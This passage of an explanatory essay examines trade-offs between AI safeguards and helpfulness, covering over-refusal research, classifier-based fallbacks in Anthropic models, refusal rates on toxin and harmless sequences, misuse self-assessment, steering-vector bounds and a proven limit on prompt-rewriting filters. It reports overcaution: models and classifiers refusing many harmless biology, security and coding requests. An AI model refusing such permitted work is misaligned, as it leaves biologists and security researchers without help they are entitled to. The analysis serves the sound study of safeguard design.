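A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) used models' internal representations to pick harmless prompts close to the line between what a model answers and refuses. Models refused these far more often than a general pool of OR-Bench prompts. The people most affected are therefore likely those whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as biologists and security researchers.

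Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows how large this drawback can be. When its classifiers flag a request, an older model answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one group of outside testers saw this happen on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and another on about 35% of the tasks in a test of long projects. The model itself was not the main cause, since Anthropic's system card (its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests) describes very low over-refusal across the areas its usage policy covers.

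*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests. They continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help an attacker. For the next version, Anthropic released the same network with cybersecurity safeguards, as Fable 5.1, and without them, as Mythos 5.1, which made it possible to measure directly how much the safeguards lowered performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

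Part of this loss comes from a deliberate choice of threshold. Anthropic writes in the Fable 5.1 system card that it set "a wider safety margin" because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. It also reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5, which is less restricted. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has a high rate of safe responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

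Two models can also refuse similar shares of dangerous requests but very different shares of harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models would screen biological sequences, some of which encode toxins. The table gives the percentages of toxin and non-toxin sequences that three Anthropic models refused to handle.

| Model | Toxin sequences | Harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
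| Opus 4.8 | 76 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 83 | 38 |

Sonnet 5 refused over five times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8. It also refused more toxins, but that difference is within the margin of error. Although a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognized a toxin, these figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed rate of tradeoff between refusing toxins and refusing harmless sequences.

Some safeguards don't rely on refusals. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have the model assess each conversation after it responds, so that people can review the suspicious ones. This can't prevent a harmful answer, but it can detect misuse. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would be high for blocking users but may be acceptable for choosing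 what to review. As models become more capable, their assessments get better at separating misuse from legitimate use, which a waterbed effect would rule out.

### One kind of attack against another

Image networks trained against one attack are often far less robust to a second attack than networks trained against that second attack. There is less evidence for language models. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports that it was slightly less robust on two attack routes. On coding requests related to cybersecurity, it refused malicious ones much more reliably but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones.

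These are losses in the everyday sense, since the baseline is the model that Sonnet 5 replaced. But the two models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show that resisting some attacks caused the weakness to others. A controlled test would train copies of one model against different classes of attack, then test the original and every copy on all of those attacks.

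### Steering a model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers. Steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector, to these numbers while the model runs. Developers find the vector by comparing the model's representations of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and a coefficient r sets how strongly they apply it.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive limits on what this gains and costs. They measure alignment by B, the probability of a wanted answer minus that of an unwanted one. If the steering vector cleanly separates the two kinds of answer, then

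B ≥ tanh(ar + c),

where a depends on the model and the vector, and c is set so that r = 0 gives the original behaviour. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. Helpfulness is the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question. If P₀ is its value without steering, then with high probability

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × k × (1 + b²r²/2)).

Here b measures how much steering disturbs unrelated answers, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how tight the bound is.

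The table applies the formulas to a model that starts with a 50% chance of a wanted answer and an 80% chance of a correct one. It uses a = b = 0.5, within the range that fits the experiments, and k = 1 for simplicity.

| Coefficient r | Chance of a wanted answer, at least (%) | Chance of a correct answer, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 79.5 |
| 1 | 73 | 78 |
| 2 | 88 | 73 |
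| 4 | 98 | 57 |

Doubling r from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the gain in alignment, from 12 points to 23, but roughly quadruples the loss of helpfulness, from half a point to two. Small changes therefore reduce helpfulness only slightly, while large ones reduce it heavily and add little further alignment.

The loss grows slowly at first because steering pushes the scores of unrelated answers up and down at random. A model turns scores into probabilities through exponentials, so raising one score by 0.1 multiplies that answer's weight by 1.105, and lowering another by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 0.905. The average is 1.005, so the wrong answers gain only half a per cent in weight. With changes of 0.2, the average is 1.020, a gain four times as large. Javanmard and colleagues' curves for linear regression have the same shape because they also start at the point of best clean performance, where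 a smooth curve is flat.

The helpfulness bound is loose in practice. Wolf and colleagues found that k was at most 0.5, and with b = 0.5 the bound then falls below the unsteered accuracy only when r exceeds about 2.8. For smaller values of r, the evidence of a loss comes from experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 towards or away from harmful and racist answers, then tested them on multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Helpfulness was highest near r = 0 and fell along a roughly parabolic curve on both sides. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse each behaviour with only a moderate loss of accuracy.

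The trade-off is specific to this method because it depends on the steering vector disturbing unrelated answers at random. Wolf and colleagues note that ordinary further training does not necessarily do this.

### The defense trilemma

A developer might instead put a filter in front of the model that rewrites dangerous prompts into safe ones. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a filter can't have all three of these properties:

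- **Continuity.** Similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- **Preserved usefulness.** Safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness.** The model's response to every rewritten prompt is safe.

The theorem assumes that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces. It also assumes that the harmfulness of the model's response varies continuously with the prompt.

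For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's number is the harmfulness of its response, and a response is safe if its harmfulness is below 0.5. The filter must leave 0.49, 0.499 and every other number below 0.5 unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though the response to 0.5 isn't safe.

This basic result may matter little in practice. In the same example, the filter could turn 0.6 into 0.4, 0.7 into 0.3, and so on. This would make every unsafe prompt safe except the one exactly at the threshold, where the response may be barely objectionable. A stronger version of the theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if harmfulness rises steeply enough at the threshold compared with how fast the filter can reduce it.

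Bhatt and colleagues tested the stronger version on a map of GPT-3.5's responses with 82 cells, using a smooth filter designed to meet its conditions. The theorem implied that three cells had to stay unsafe. All three did, but so did 65 others, so most of the remaining failures came from the choice of filter rather than the proven limit.

The theorem doesn't cover many real safeguards, including safety training, checks on the model's answers, and classifiers that refuse a prompt instead of rewriting it. A classifier with a threshold isn't continuous, because it can allow one prompt and refuse a nearly identical one. When Bhatt and colleagues tried filters that didn't have to be continuous on the same map, the number of unsafe cells fell from 66 with no filter to 55 with the most limited filter and to zero with the most powerful ones.

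The trilemma is an impossibility result because it rules out one combination of properties. A waterbed effect would also require that fixing one failure create or worsen another, which the theorem does not imply. In the numerical example, the filter makes almost every unsafe prompt safe without changing any safe ones.
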